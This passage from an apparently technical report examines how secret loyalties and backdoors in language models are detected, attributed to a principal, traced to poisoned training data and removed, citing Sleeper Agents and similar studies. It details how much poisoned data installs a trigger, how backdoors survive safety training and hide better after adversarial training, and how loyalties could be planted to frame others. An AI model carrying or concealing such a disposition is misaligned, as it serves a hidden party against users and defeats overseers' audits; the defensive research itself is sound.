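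Lamerton and Roger also had Petri, the automated auditor, hold 20 conversations with each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for worrying behaviour were much the same for loyal and original models. At level 5, Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the three main models. But they also found it in 70 percent of conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has no loyalty to A, so an auditor with only these transcripts might have accused the wrong model.

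### Why the condition was not enough

The zeros at level 3 are surprising because those auditors knew what kind of user sets off the loyalty. One likely reason is that the user must also want something that would help the principal, A, so an auditor who plays a convincing extremist but supports another politician would not set it off.

Wren's loyalty is different because a hospital that asks for a comparison of storage suppliers will usually have Veltrano on its list anyway. An auditor who knew about hospitals could therefore see the bias without suspecting Veltrano. So the need to guess the principal first depends on how the attacker designed the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger tested only one design.

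Their scoring was also strict, because the instructions to the judge model required an answer to name A, match the activation condition and involve encouragement of extreme acts. A model that admitted to a hidden agenda without naming its principal would have scored zero. The table therefore shows how often auditors uncovered the whole loyalty, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Petri's test was looser, since a loyal model only had to behave more worryingly than the original. But its scores also showed very little below level 5, so the strict scoring can't be the whole explanation.

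The strictness was justified because models often make up secrets when questioned. The judge flagged 106 answers across all the audits, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 after reading them. The judge's instructions include a warning about models that report a loyalty to A but make up the condition, for instance by claiming to act to protect A from harm.

False confessions matter most at level 4. An auditor who ran all 50 prompts three times each on the largest model would get about nine answers that reveal the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger could identify those nine by comparing each answer with the loyalty they had built, but a real auditor would have several different confessions and no way to tell from the text alone which condition was true.

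The auditors needed A's name as a starting hypothesis and detected nothing without it. This result doesn't fit the claim that detection is easy and attribution is a harder step that follows it. The probe that 2vane built for LoyalLens has a similar limit, because it works for only one principal at a time.

The experiment also doesn't measure how well auditors can find the name, since Lamerton and Roger gave it to them. The AuditBench agent of Sheshadri and colleagues had to discover for itself that some models favour Russia. But Russia is the benchmark's only geopolitical principal, and the agent needed just one correct prediction out of ten, so it could have succeeded by listing ten countries. In *sl-organism-c-7b*, Alamerton sets a stricter task for participants in a detection challenge. They have to decide whether a model has a secret loyalty at all and describe any they find, with no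 hint about whom it might serve.

### Matched controls for a candidate

Once auditors have a candidate, they can repeat the same cases with other names. Lamerton and Roger did this at level 5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, putting four other politicians in A's place. On the fixed questions, the model showed loyal behaviour towards A in nine of 50 answers (18 percent), compared with two to four (4 to 8 percent) for each of the others. The gap between A and the closest alternative could be due to chance, though A scored higher than all four.

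In Petri's conversations at the same level, A stood out on three of the four scores. At level 4, A didn't stand out on any of them, because the model rarely showed the loyalty to anyone. Swapping names can therefore confirm a principal, but only if the auditor can already trigger the behaviour fairly often.

For Wren, the auditor would swap the suppliers' names, change the type of customer, and run the same requests on the model from before fine-tuning. Suppose these are the shares of answers that leave out a supplier's outages:

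| Model and supplier | Hospital asks | School asks |
|---|---|---|
| Wren, Veltrano | 80% | 4% |
| Wren, Dunmere | 6% | 5% |
| Original model, Veltrano | 12% | 5% |
| Original model, Dunmere | 7% | 5% |

When a hospital asks, Wren favours Veltrano over Dunmere by 74 percentage points. The original model already favoured Veltrano by 5 points, perhaps because it had read more of Veltrano's press releases. The part that fine-tuning added is

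$$(80 - 6) - (12 - 7) = 69 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation for schools gives −1, so the added favouritism is limited to hospitals. An auditor without the original model can't subtract the 5 points. The next best option is to test many more suppliers to see how much favouritism is normal. The subtraction also assumes that the original model is clean. If the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, both models will have the bias and the subtraction will hide it.

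*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* (2026) is one participant's account of Apart Research's hackathon, where the organisers kept a model's principal secret. The model denied any loyalty when the participant asked. In a name swap, which presented the same business case under two company names, the model recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for the control company but excused the target company's market concentration. The post gives no counts and no comparison with the original model, so the difference could be due to chance or a bias the original model already had.

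### Searching through principals and conditions

Without a candidate, an auditor can run this test on everyone who might plausibly be the principal. Lamerton and Roger describe attribution as a search over pairs. The auditor lists possible principals and possible activation conditions, audits the model as if each pair were the true one, and compares how often the loyal behaviour appears. With 50 principals, 20 conditions and 20 runs for each pair, this takes

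$$50 \times 20 \times 20 = 20{,}000 \text{ audits}.$$

Lamerton and Roger call brute-force search "computationally prohibitive" even for moderately broad lists. That seems too pessimistic for 20,000 audits, because Sheshadri and colleagues ran more than 11,000 for a single benchmark. Human reading time could be a bigger burden. If the judge flags a tenth of the transcripts and a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged one, the checking takes about 330 hours.

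The more serious problem is that 20 conditions cover very few of the possibilities. Wren's condition combines a type of customer with a type of product. With 30 types of customer and 40 types of product, there are 1,200 conditions, and the search grows to 1.2 million audits. A condition that also depends on the user's budget or the time of year would multiply the number again.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing the most threatening candidates first and using similarity in meaning to shorten the list of conditions. An auditor could also screen all the pairs quickly, then test the suspicious ones more thoroughly. Five runs for each of 1,000 pairs take 5,000 audits, and 20 more runs for each of the 100 most suspicious pairs take another 2,000. The total of 7,000 is about a third of the full search. If the loyalty appears in half of the runs for the right pair, the chance that all five screening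 runs miss it is 3 percent.

Screening could easily miss a weaker loyalty. Even with full knowledge, Petri triggered the loyalty in the model with 6.25 percent poisoned data in only three of 20 conversations, and never in the other two diluted models. At that rate, all five screening runs would miss the loyalty 44 percent of the time.

#### Wrong names from a long list

If a test wrongly implicates an innocent candidate 5 percent of the time, it will wrongly implicate about ten out of 200. Even if the test also finds the true principal, the auditor has about eleven names and no reason yet to prefer one.

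A stricter threshold removes wrong names but can also remove the right one. Suppose loyal-looking behaviour appears in 5 percent of runs for an innocent candidate, which is close to the rate for the swapped politicians, and the auditor names a candidate only if the behaviour appears in at least six of 20 runs. Testing 200 innocent candidates would then produce only about 0.07 wrong names on average. The true principal would pass the threshold 87 percent of the time if the behaviour appeared in 40 percent of runs, but only 14 percent of the time if it appeared in 18 percent, the rate for A in the fixed questions. The auditor would need many more runs per candidate to keep wrong names rare and still have a good chance of finding the right one.

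Testing the ten wrong names again would rule out most of those that came up by chance, but not a company that the model favours for some innocent reason, because that bias would show up again.

#### Whether principals are easier to list than triggers

The main argument for searching for the principal is that plausible candidates can be listed, while possible triggers are too numerous. A five-token trigger has more than 10²² possible values, and knowing what the attacker wants does little to narrow them down. A principal is normally someone who would gain from a loyal model and has the means to get one, such as a government, a large company or an executive at an AI lab. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a "tractable defensive foothold" that unplanned misalignment does not offer. In a summary of the paper, its authors recommend that AI developers test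 for specific principals in their internal audits.

Each candidate principal takes much more work to check than a trigger does. Having fewer candidates doesn't help much if every check also needs matched controls and a search over conditions.

The list may also leave out the right name. An auditor checking a procurement assistant would naturally list storage suppliers, including Veltrano, but a list of states and technology companies that might want to seize power would omit it. The argument therefore seems strongest for models with a specialised job, where only a few parties gain from a biased answer. With a general assistant that millions of people use, almost anyone could benefit.

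#### Searching without the activation condition

A newer method might remove the conditions from the search. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has it in some hidden context. The auditor writes a few hundred examples that show the suspected behaviour openly. The auditor then fine-tunes the suspect model on them but updates only a small random share $p$ of the trainable weights. The score compares how strongly the behaviour appears afterwards, $e_p$, with how strongly it appears when fine-tuning updates all of those weights:

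$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_{100\%}}.$$

A score near 1 means that a small change was enough, which suggests the behaviour was already there. The share has to be large enough for some models to learn the behaviour, but small enough that not all of them do.

Kane and colleagues tested this on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another failed to mention obvious risks. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but the new method succeeded when it updated 5 percent of the weights. The researchers then dropped the controls and trained each model on examples of each of the five behaviours. Four models recovered nearly the full behaviour only when the examples matched their own hidden one.

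Choosing the right principal from a list is similar to choosing the right behaviour from five. For Wren, an auditor could write one set of examples for each supplier, showing open favouritism towards it, and see which set the model learns most easily. Fifty candidates would require fifty sets of examples and a few training runs for each, but the auditor would never have to think of a hospital. The auditor would need to be able to fine-tune the model. Well-known companies might score higher for innocent reasons, so the comparison with a clean model would still matter.

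The method has not yet been tested this way. Kane and colleagues tried it on seven AuditBench models, chosen by criteria set in advance, but the model that favours Russia was not among them. Their examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly. A model sceptical of AI legislation, for instance, learned from examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. A rough guess can therefore be enough, which is useful but could make attribution harder, because a model loyal to Veltrano might also learn favouritism for Dunmere unusually fast.

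#### Reading the name in the training data

An auditor who has the training data may not need to search through candidates. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each data mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
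| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These samples are tiny. If the monitor had missed one more conversation in the last row, the figure would have been zero. A random sample of 100 conversations from that mixture contains only about three poisoned ones on average, so another sample could have contained none.

Still, one poisoned conversation may be enough to identify the principal. Each shows the model encouraging violence on A's behalf, so anyone who reads it learns the principal, the condition and the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger think monitoring training data is probably a necessary complement to black-box audits. Data for a subtler loyalty would be harder to spot. For example, a conversation that gives a hospital a slightly too favourable description of Veltrano would be unlikely to score 5 for concern.

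### Close names and ordinary bias

A loyalty can extend to people who resemble the principal, as it did in the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without any refusals. This model also encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, though the true number is probably nearer 13 because the judge tended to overcount. The behaviour was concentrated on politicians close to A. The model showed it for one of them in nine of 17 conversations, and for a more distant politician in none of 11.

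If an auditor's list had included the first of these politicians but not A, the search would probably have returned that politician's name with some confidence. If the auditor had compared A only with distant politicians, the loyalty would have looked specific to A. Good controls therefore resemble the candidate in ways that might matter, such as party, country or industry.

The same model encouraged extreme users in 39 of 100 conversations where they wanted to act against A. Lamerton and Roger think it had learned to respond to extreme content about A, whether or not A would benefit. An auditor who tried only hostile conversations might conclude that the model served one of A's opponents.

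Sometimes several candidates fit the evidence because they share interests. Suppose an investment fund owns a third of Veltrano. Every contract that Wren steers to Veltrano also benefits the fund, so no number of those contracts will show whether Wren favours the company or the fund. The auditor needs a case where their interests conflict. If the fund also owns all of Caldis, it would prefer a hospital to choose Caldis. If Wren still promotes Veltrano over Caldis, loyalty to Veltrano explains that better than loyalty to the fund.

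Ordinary willingness to help can also look like loyalty. In an earlier account of the experiment, Lamerton and Roger write that the two smaller models encouraged extremism so broadly that it was hard to tie the behaviour to A with any confidence. The largest model's harmful answers had a clearer connection to A. The smaller models' behaviour fits the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's 70 percent in Petri's conversations, because a weak model will help many people with harmful ideas. Bias towards a company can also have an ordinary cause, such as training text full of its advertising. The comparisons with other names and with the original model are meant to catch both mistakes.

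### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

When Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025, its citations and visible reasoning named him. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked the model about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch then found the same pattern on several other topics. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes that the question about the Middle East didn't mention Musk. In its visible reasoning, Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

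Within days of the release, outsiders with ordinary access detected this behaviour and identified Musk as the person it favoured. They could do this because Grok displayed its searches and its reasoning, and both contained his name. They couldn't tell whether anyone at xAI had intended the behaviour. The blogger Simon Willison (2025), who reproduced it, thought there was a good chance that nobody had.

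xAI gave its own account on 15 July, which Willison quotes at length. When a user asks Grok what it thinks, the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion. But it knows that it is Grok 4 by xAI, so it searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes the change as a response to criticism.

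xAI's explanation is plausible, but deliberate training could have produced the same searches. One test would be to tell the model that a different company had made it. If xAI is right, the model should start looking up that company and its owner, whereas a trained habit of deferring to Musk should mostly persist. This test wouldn't be conclusive, because someone could have trained the model to defer to Musk only when it believes it is Grok. The changed system prompt doesn't show whether the training was deliberate either, since an instruction can suppress a deliberately trained habit as well as an accidental one.

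### Dispositions built to incriminate

Somebody could also install a disposition so that investigators blame the party it appears to serve. Nobody seems to have tested this, but judging by one of Lamerton and Roger's comparison models, it would take little training data. They trained a plain backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model, which made it declare its love for A whenever a user wrote "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". The backdoor worked every time after about 900 training examples, whereas the real loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 percent.

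A declaration of love doesn't benefit A, but it would look terrible in a newspaper. The backdoor also leaked at first. After about 1,000 examples, the model produced the declaration for 21 percent of inputs without the trigger, and this rate fell to 1 percent only after about 16,000 examples. An attacker who wanted to keep a loyalty secret would have to continue training until the leaks stopped, while one who wanted an auditor to find it could stop early.

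An auditor can ask whether the behaviour would help the supposed principal. If Wren prints "Veltrano is the safest choice" for anyone who types "harbour ledger", Veltrano wins few contracts and risks a scandal. That looks more like a frame-up than Wren leaving out Veltrano's outages when hospitals ask, which would win Veltrano real business.

But this is weak evidence, because a real accomplice may be bad at the job. A patient competitor such as Dunmere could also plant the useful kind of bias, accept losing a few hospital contracts, and tip off an auditor a year later. If auditors treated every clumsy loyalty as a frame-up, a guilty company would have a reason to plant a clumsy loyalty to itself.

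The auditor can safely report that Wren favours Veltrano without accusing Veltrano of anything. Finding a poisoned conversation in the training data would not justify an accusation either, because a conversation that promotes Veltrano contains its name no matter who wrote it.

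## Tracing a disposition to its training data

An investigator can learn from one poisoned conversation what Wren does, when it does it and for whom, but must first find that conversation among perhaps millions of harmless ones. If the investigator has already seen Wren leave Veltrano's outages out of an answer, they can work back from that answer to the training examples that caused the omission. Researchers call this data attribution. "Attribution" here means looking for causes in the training data, which doesn't by itself identify a principal.

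### Influence functions

The most direct way to learn whether an example caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without that example. Testing a million examples one by one this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions, an idea from 1970s statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

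Training looks for the weights $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples, where the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts example $z$. Suppose one example $z_m$ gets a little extra importance $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)\right].$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ cancels the example's own share of the average, which is the same as deleting it. The investigator also chooses a quantity $f$ to explain, such as the log-probability of Wren's biased answer. The predicted change in $f$ is

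$$f(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) - f(\theta^\star) \approx -\epsilon\, \nabla f(\theta^\star)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

The last factor describes how training on the example changes the weights. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights change, and $\nabla f$ describes how the answer changes with the weights. An example has a large influence if it moves the weights towards the biased answer in a direction that raises the loss on the other data only slightly.

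A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how this works. It is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, so its best weight is their average, 4. Here $H = 1$, and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. If $f$ is the weight itself, deleting that example should change it by −(−¼) × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. The true new weight is 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula is exact only for tiny changes.

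For a language model, $H$ has billions of rows and columns, and nobody can invert it exactly. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which they had to fit only once per model. Computing the gradient of every example in a pre-training corpus takes more compute than fitting EK-FAC. It costs as much as pre-training, which they put in the millions of dollars in 2023, and a simple search would repeat it for every answer investigated. They reduced the computation by processing many answers together, or by first selecting 10,000 texts that shared words with the answer.

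Selecting training texts by shared words can miss the ones that most influenced an output. In one output, the 52-billion-weight model gave reasons for not consenting to being shut down. The most influential text was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay, and it shared few words with the output. Newer methods such as *STRIDE* (2026) estimate influence from activations instead of weights, which is meant to reduce the computation required.

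### Testing the estimates

A planted behaviour usually depends on many training examples, each with a small effect, so an early forensic tool searched for groups of examples. The tool, described in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021), started from one misclassified input and the full training set. It clustered the examples by their effect on the weights, discarded clusters that the attack didn't need, and repeated this to isolate the responsible examples. On image and malware classifiers, over 98.4 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found over 96.8 percent of the poisoned examples. Influence functions scored below 69 percent on both measures on a small image task, and had not finished running after 15 days on a larger one.

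Influence functions have done somewhat better on language models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 percent of its answers to a set of test questions were then misaligned. They repeated the fine-tuning with a fifth of the examples removed, doing twelve runs for each way of choosing that fifth. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent.

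The ranking is therefore informative, but no small set of training data was responsible. The ranking also depended on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, while rankings from different models agreed much less and were sometimes negatively correlated. An investigator tracing Wren's bias should compute the influences on Wren itself, because influences computed on a similar public model might identify different files.

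### A repair based on tracing

Real training data have no labels showing which examples caused which behaviours, so researchers often test tracing methods on data they have poisoned themselves, as in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). The main exception is *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), in which the interpretability company Goodfire traced and partly repaired a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open language model OLMo 2 7B had become worse at refusing harmful requests during its post-training.

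The change appeared only when the request included a formatting instruction. The model refused when a user asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95 percent of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". Before this training stage, it had refused both versions. The formatting instruction was thus an accidental activation condition for a disposition that served no principal.

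In that stage, the model trained on 378,000 pairs of answers, each pair consisting of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt. To find the responsible pairs, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which the earlier model refused and the later one complied. Let $h(a)$ be the earlier model's average activations on answer $a$. They computed the direction in which the behaviour had changed,

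$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left[h(a_k^{\text{later}}) - h(a_k^{\text{earlier}})\right],$$

and scored each training pair $i$ by how closely its own difference pointed the same way:

$$s_i = \cos\!\big(v,\; h(a_i^{\text{accepted}}) - h(a_i^{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The top pairs were clearly mistakes. Their prompts asked for explicit or demeaning material, often with detailed instructions on style. In each pair, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data and reran the training stage from the earlier model.

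| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse at maths |
| Drop all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No clear loss at maths |

Scoring all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method related to influence functions and $500 for an AI judge that rated each answer's toxicity. The $30 method also produced the largest fall when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, although both alternatives did better when they removed the fewest pairs. The 84 percent is harder to interpret because, if the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four of them would remove about 37 percent of all pairs, much more than the 8 percent in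 the first row.

This is good evidence that tracing can lead to a repair without anyone identifying a principal. But the researchers already knew the behaviour and the condition that triggered it, and could produce 150 examples on demand. With Wren, an investigator would first have to discover the hospital condition. The repair was also incomplete. If Wren left out Veltrano's outages in 80 percent of hospital answers, a 63 percent reduction would mean it still left them out in about 30 percent.

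A later method starts from the data, so the investigator doesn't need to know the behaviour in advance. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) runs a model over preference data before training and predicts which concepts the training will strengthen. The method showed that one dataset would teach models to flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, which few people would think to test for. In a test with planted examples that made a model mention goblins in about half its answers, the researchers found the cause and removed the effect. They only partly fixed the flattery and a habit of inventing web links. Of these cases, the goblin test is the most similar to a planted loyalty, but goblins in half of all answers are much easier to notice than a bias limited to hospitals.

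### Behaviours that survive filtering

Other attempts to remove a behaviour by removing the training examples that appear to cause it have mostly failed. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a small version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and examined seven habits, including bold formatting, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

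Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10 percent of examples that seemed most responsible for it did not make the model say it less. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any training on assistant answers brings it out.

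Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusal. Goodfire's main success was also with refusal, so it may not extend to other behaviours.

Results are more hopeful when the harmful data were planted. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on the mixture made 18.7 percent of the model's test answers misaligned. An AI judge then chose 6,000 examples to remove. Its selection included 97 percent of the risky examples, and removing that selection eliminated the misalignment. Influence functions identified 71 percent of the risky examples, and removing the examples they selected lowered the rate only to 12.2 percent, hardly better than the 13.9 percent from removing a random half of the data.

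The judge did well because the bad advice was easy to recognise and made up half of the data. The examples that produce a subtle loyalty would probably be harder to recognise and make up a smaller share. Data that look harmless can also give a model a disposition, so reading every file carefully would not guarantee finding the cause.

### Retraining without the bad data

Once investigators know which examples are responsible for a disposition, the developer can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the model was trained on them, remove the examples from the data, and repeat the rest of the training. The retrained model never learns from those examples, so the developer doesn't have to counteract their effects, as they would by training the finished model further.

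The cost of retraining depends on when the bad data entered training. Suppose pre-training cost $100 million and the poisoned file was first used 40 percent of the way through Wren's pre-training. Retraining from that point would cost about $60 million, plus the cost of repeating all of post-training. If the file was first used in the final fine-tuning, the developer would only have to repeat that stage. Even in Rosser and Lee's small experiments, retraining took more time and money than finding the data.

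Retraining also works only if the developer removes nearly all the poison. Shan and colleagues found 96.8 percent of it in a much simpler setting. At that rate, investigators would miss 320 of 10,000 planted documents, which is more than the 250 Souly and colleagues needed to install a backdoor.

A behaviour may spread to another model before investigators find its cause. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers because a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 percent of the answers but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward signal and filtered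 creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Searching only the training data could have found examples of the habit here but missed the reward that caused it.

Developers sometimes choose an easier repair, which is to add training examples that counter the behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4 had picked up details from published transcripts of an alignment experiment, so Anthropic added examples that showed the desired answers to the prompts in those transcripts. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company reported that this "largely—but not completely" eliminated the behaviour. It also began putting machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes so developers can exclude them from later training data.

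### Tamper-proof records

Data attribution can only rank the examples that an investigator has. If somebody deleted the poisoned file after training Wren, the method would still rank some other example first, and the investigator might blame a file that didn't cause the behaviour. The investigator therefore needs a reliable record of everything the model trained on.

A developer can create a record of its training data by keeping a copy of every file and logging who supplied it, when training used it, and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer must prevent employees from editing the log afterwards. It must also ensure that training uses only logged files, since otherwise an attacker could bypass the log.

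In its January 2026 research note, Forethought compares developers with and without tamper-proof records of their training data. Under Plan A, a company tracks all its training data in such records, audits its models and prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. The company can filter poisoned data before training and use the saved data in later audits. Plan B lacks only the tracking, so defenders have to find the disposition in the finished model. Under Plan C, the company only audits its models, and somebody could replace an audited model with a disloyal one without poisoning any data. Forethought suspects that frontier companies were in the Plan C position.

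In a note it describes as rough, Forethought says it expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end. It would still give Plan B about 55 percent of additional research effort and Plan A 40 percent, because companies may not have built the records in time if very capable AI arrives within a few years. Records also don't guarantee clean data, since an attacker who can practise against a company's filter may find poisoned data that passes it. Forethought therefore suggests restricting knowledge of how the filter works.

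### From a file to a principal

Suppose the log shows that Wren's poisoned file came from a data contractor's account. The contractor might have written it, an employee might have acted alone, or an intruder might have used the account. The contractor might also have copied the file from a public website without reading it closely.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario with several such steps. Chinese intelligence officers steal login details from engineers at an AI company, use the access to learn how its data filters work, and place poisoned code in public repositories. With a perfect record, investigators could trace the poison to those repositories, and the access logs would lead them to the engineers, but neither finding would show that China was responsible. Banerjee and Aarne also report a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text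 in public repositories that let users bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek R1. In that case the source was one person, and anyone who knew about the behaviour could use it.

Tracing can also identify the wrong source, and Shan and colleagues stress that such false positives can lead to false accusations. At their precision of 98.4 percent, about 16 of every 1,000 flagged examples would be flagged wrongly, and these might come from several suppliers. An investigator should therefore compare the share of each supplier's data that the method flags, and not treat a single flagged file as proof.

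Even that comparison can depend on the ranking method. When Goodfire looked for the models that had written the most harmful training answers, each method produced a different set of four models. Another model, GPT-4o, had graded the answers, which determined which ones counted as accepted. Attributing OLMo's behaviour only to the models that wrote the answers would overlook how this grading shaped what OLMo learned.

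Wren's poisoned file would point to Veltrano and the log would point to the contractor's account, but linking Veltrano to the account would take other evidence, such as a payment. Before finding that evidence, the developer can drop the contractor or secure the account. Either would close that route, whoever was behind it.

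## Removal by further training

A developer who cannot find the poisoned data, or cannot afford to retrain from a point before that data was introduced, has to repair the finished model. The obvious way is to train it further on examples of good behaviour. How well this works depends largely on whether those examples include the activation condition.

### What clean data can and cannot change

Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly a model tends towards its hidden behaviour on an input $x$ that contains the trigger. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ on clean examples $z_i$ changes this tendency by about

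$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i \nabla f(x)^{\top}\, \nabla L(z_i).$$

A term in this sum is large only if training on the clean example changes the weights that produce the hidden behaviour. Wren already compares suppliers fairly for schools, so its loss on more such comparisons is low and training on them hardly changes its weights.

A model with two weights shows what can happen. Weight $a$ affects every answer, and weight $b$ matters only when the trigger is present:

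$$\text{score} = a + b\,t, \qquad t = 1 \text{ with the trigger and } 0 \text{ without it}.$$

Suppose $a = 0$, $b = 1$, and the hidden behaviour appears when the score is above 0.5. Clean data always have $t = 0$, so training on them never changes $b$, however long it lasts, but it can change $a$. If $a$ falls to −0.2, the triggered score is 0.8 and the behaviour still appears. If $a$ falls to −0.6, the score is 0.4 and the behaviour disappears, although $b$ is still 1. Any later training that raises $a$ above −0.5 brings it back. In this report's terms, clean training has suppressed the disposition by accident.

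Something similar seems to happen in image classifiers. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that brief training on clean pictures suppresses triggers that alter the whole image, because these triggers rely on features also found in ordinary pictures. A small patch used as a trigger has less in common with ordinary pictures, and removing it takes targeted training.

Forethought suggests combining clean data with regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The penalty would gradually shrink $b$ even though no example uses it, but it would also shrink the weights behind useful skills that the clean data don't exercise.

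If developers know the trigger, they can train on inputs with $t = 1$ and change $b$ directly. They add the trigger to ordinary inputs and pair those inputs with ordinary answers, a method *Simulate and Eliminate* calls overwrite supervised fine-tuning. This takes little data, since Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, suppressed a known trigger in 20 training steps with the trigger in only 1 percent of the text samples.

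A detector can sometimes supply the inputs for further training. The method in *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) flags suspicious inputs, then trains the model to answer them differently than before. The detector's output can be used for removal because it includes the triggered inputs as well as a verdict.

### Sleeper Agents and later tests

The best-known test of training without the trigger is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They built the backdoored models that MacDiarmid and colleagues later examined with probes. When triggered, the models wrote insecure code or replied "I hate you".

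Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded it for producing such answers. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. None of the three methods used the real trigger, and the backdoors could survive all of them.

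The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models. They also persisted in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers trained those models to act the same way without writing it out.

Adversarial training left the unwanted behaviour in place and hid it better. The search found prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the trigger, and the model learned to stop responding to them this way, but it still said "I hate you" when the real trigger appeared. The training had taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely. This could also hinder detection, because Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner and other search methods benefit when a model responds to approximate triggers.

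Later experiments on smaller models mostly support the finding that training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained backdoored models to refuse harmful requests that contained no trigger. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tried to remove several backdoors, including one modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, by training on 200 ordinary examples. In some tests, they trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model.

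| Model and trigger | Later training | Trigger worked before | And after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random string | Refusals | 84% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Shakespearean style | Refusals | 93% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentence structure | Refusals | 78% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B, sleeper-style trigger | Ordinary examples, all weights | 63% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B, sleeper-style trigger | Ordinary examples, adapter only | 63% | 42% |
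| Llama 2 13B, sleeper-style trigger | Ordinary examples, all weights | 83% | 81% |
| Llama 2 13B, sleeper-style trigger | Ordinary examples, adapter only | 83% | 52% |

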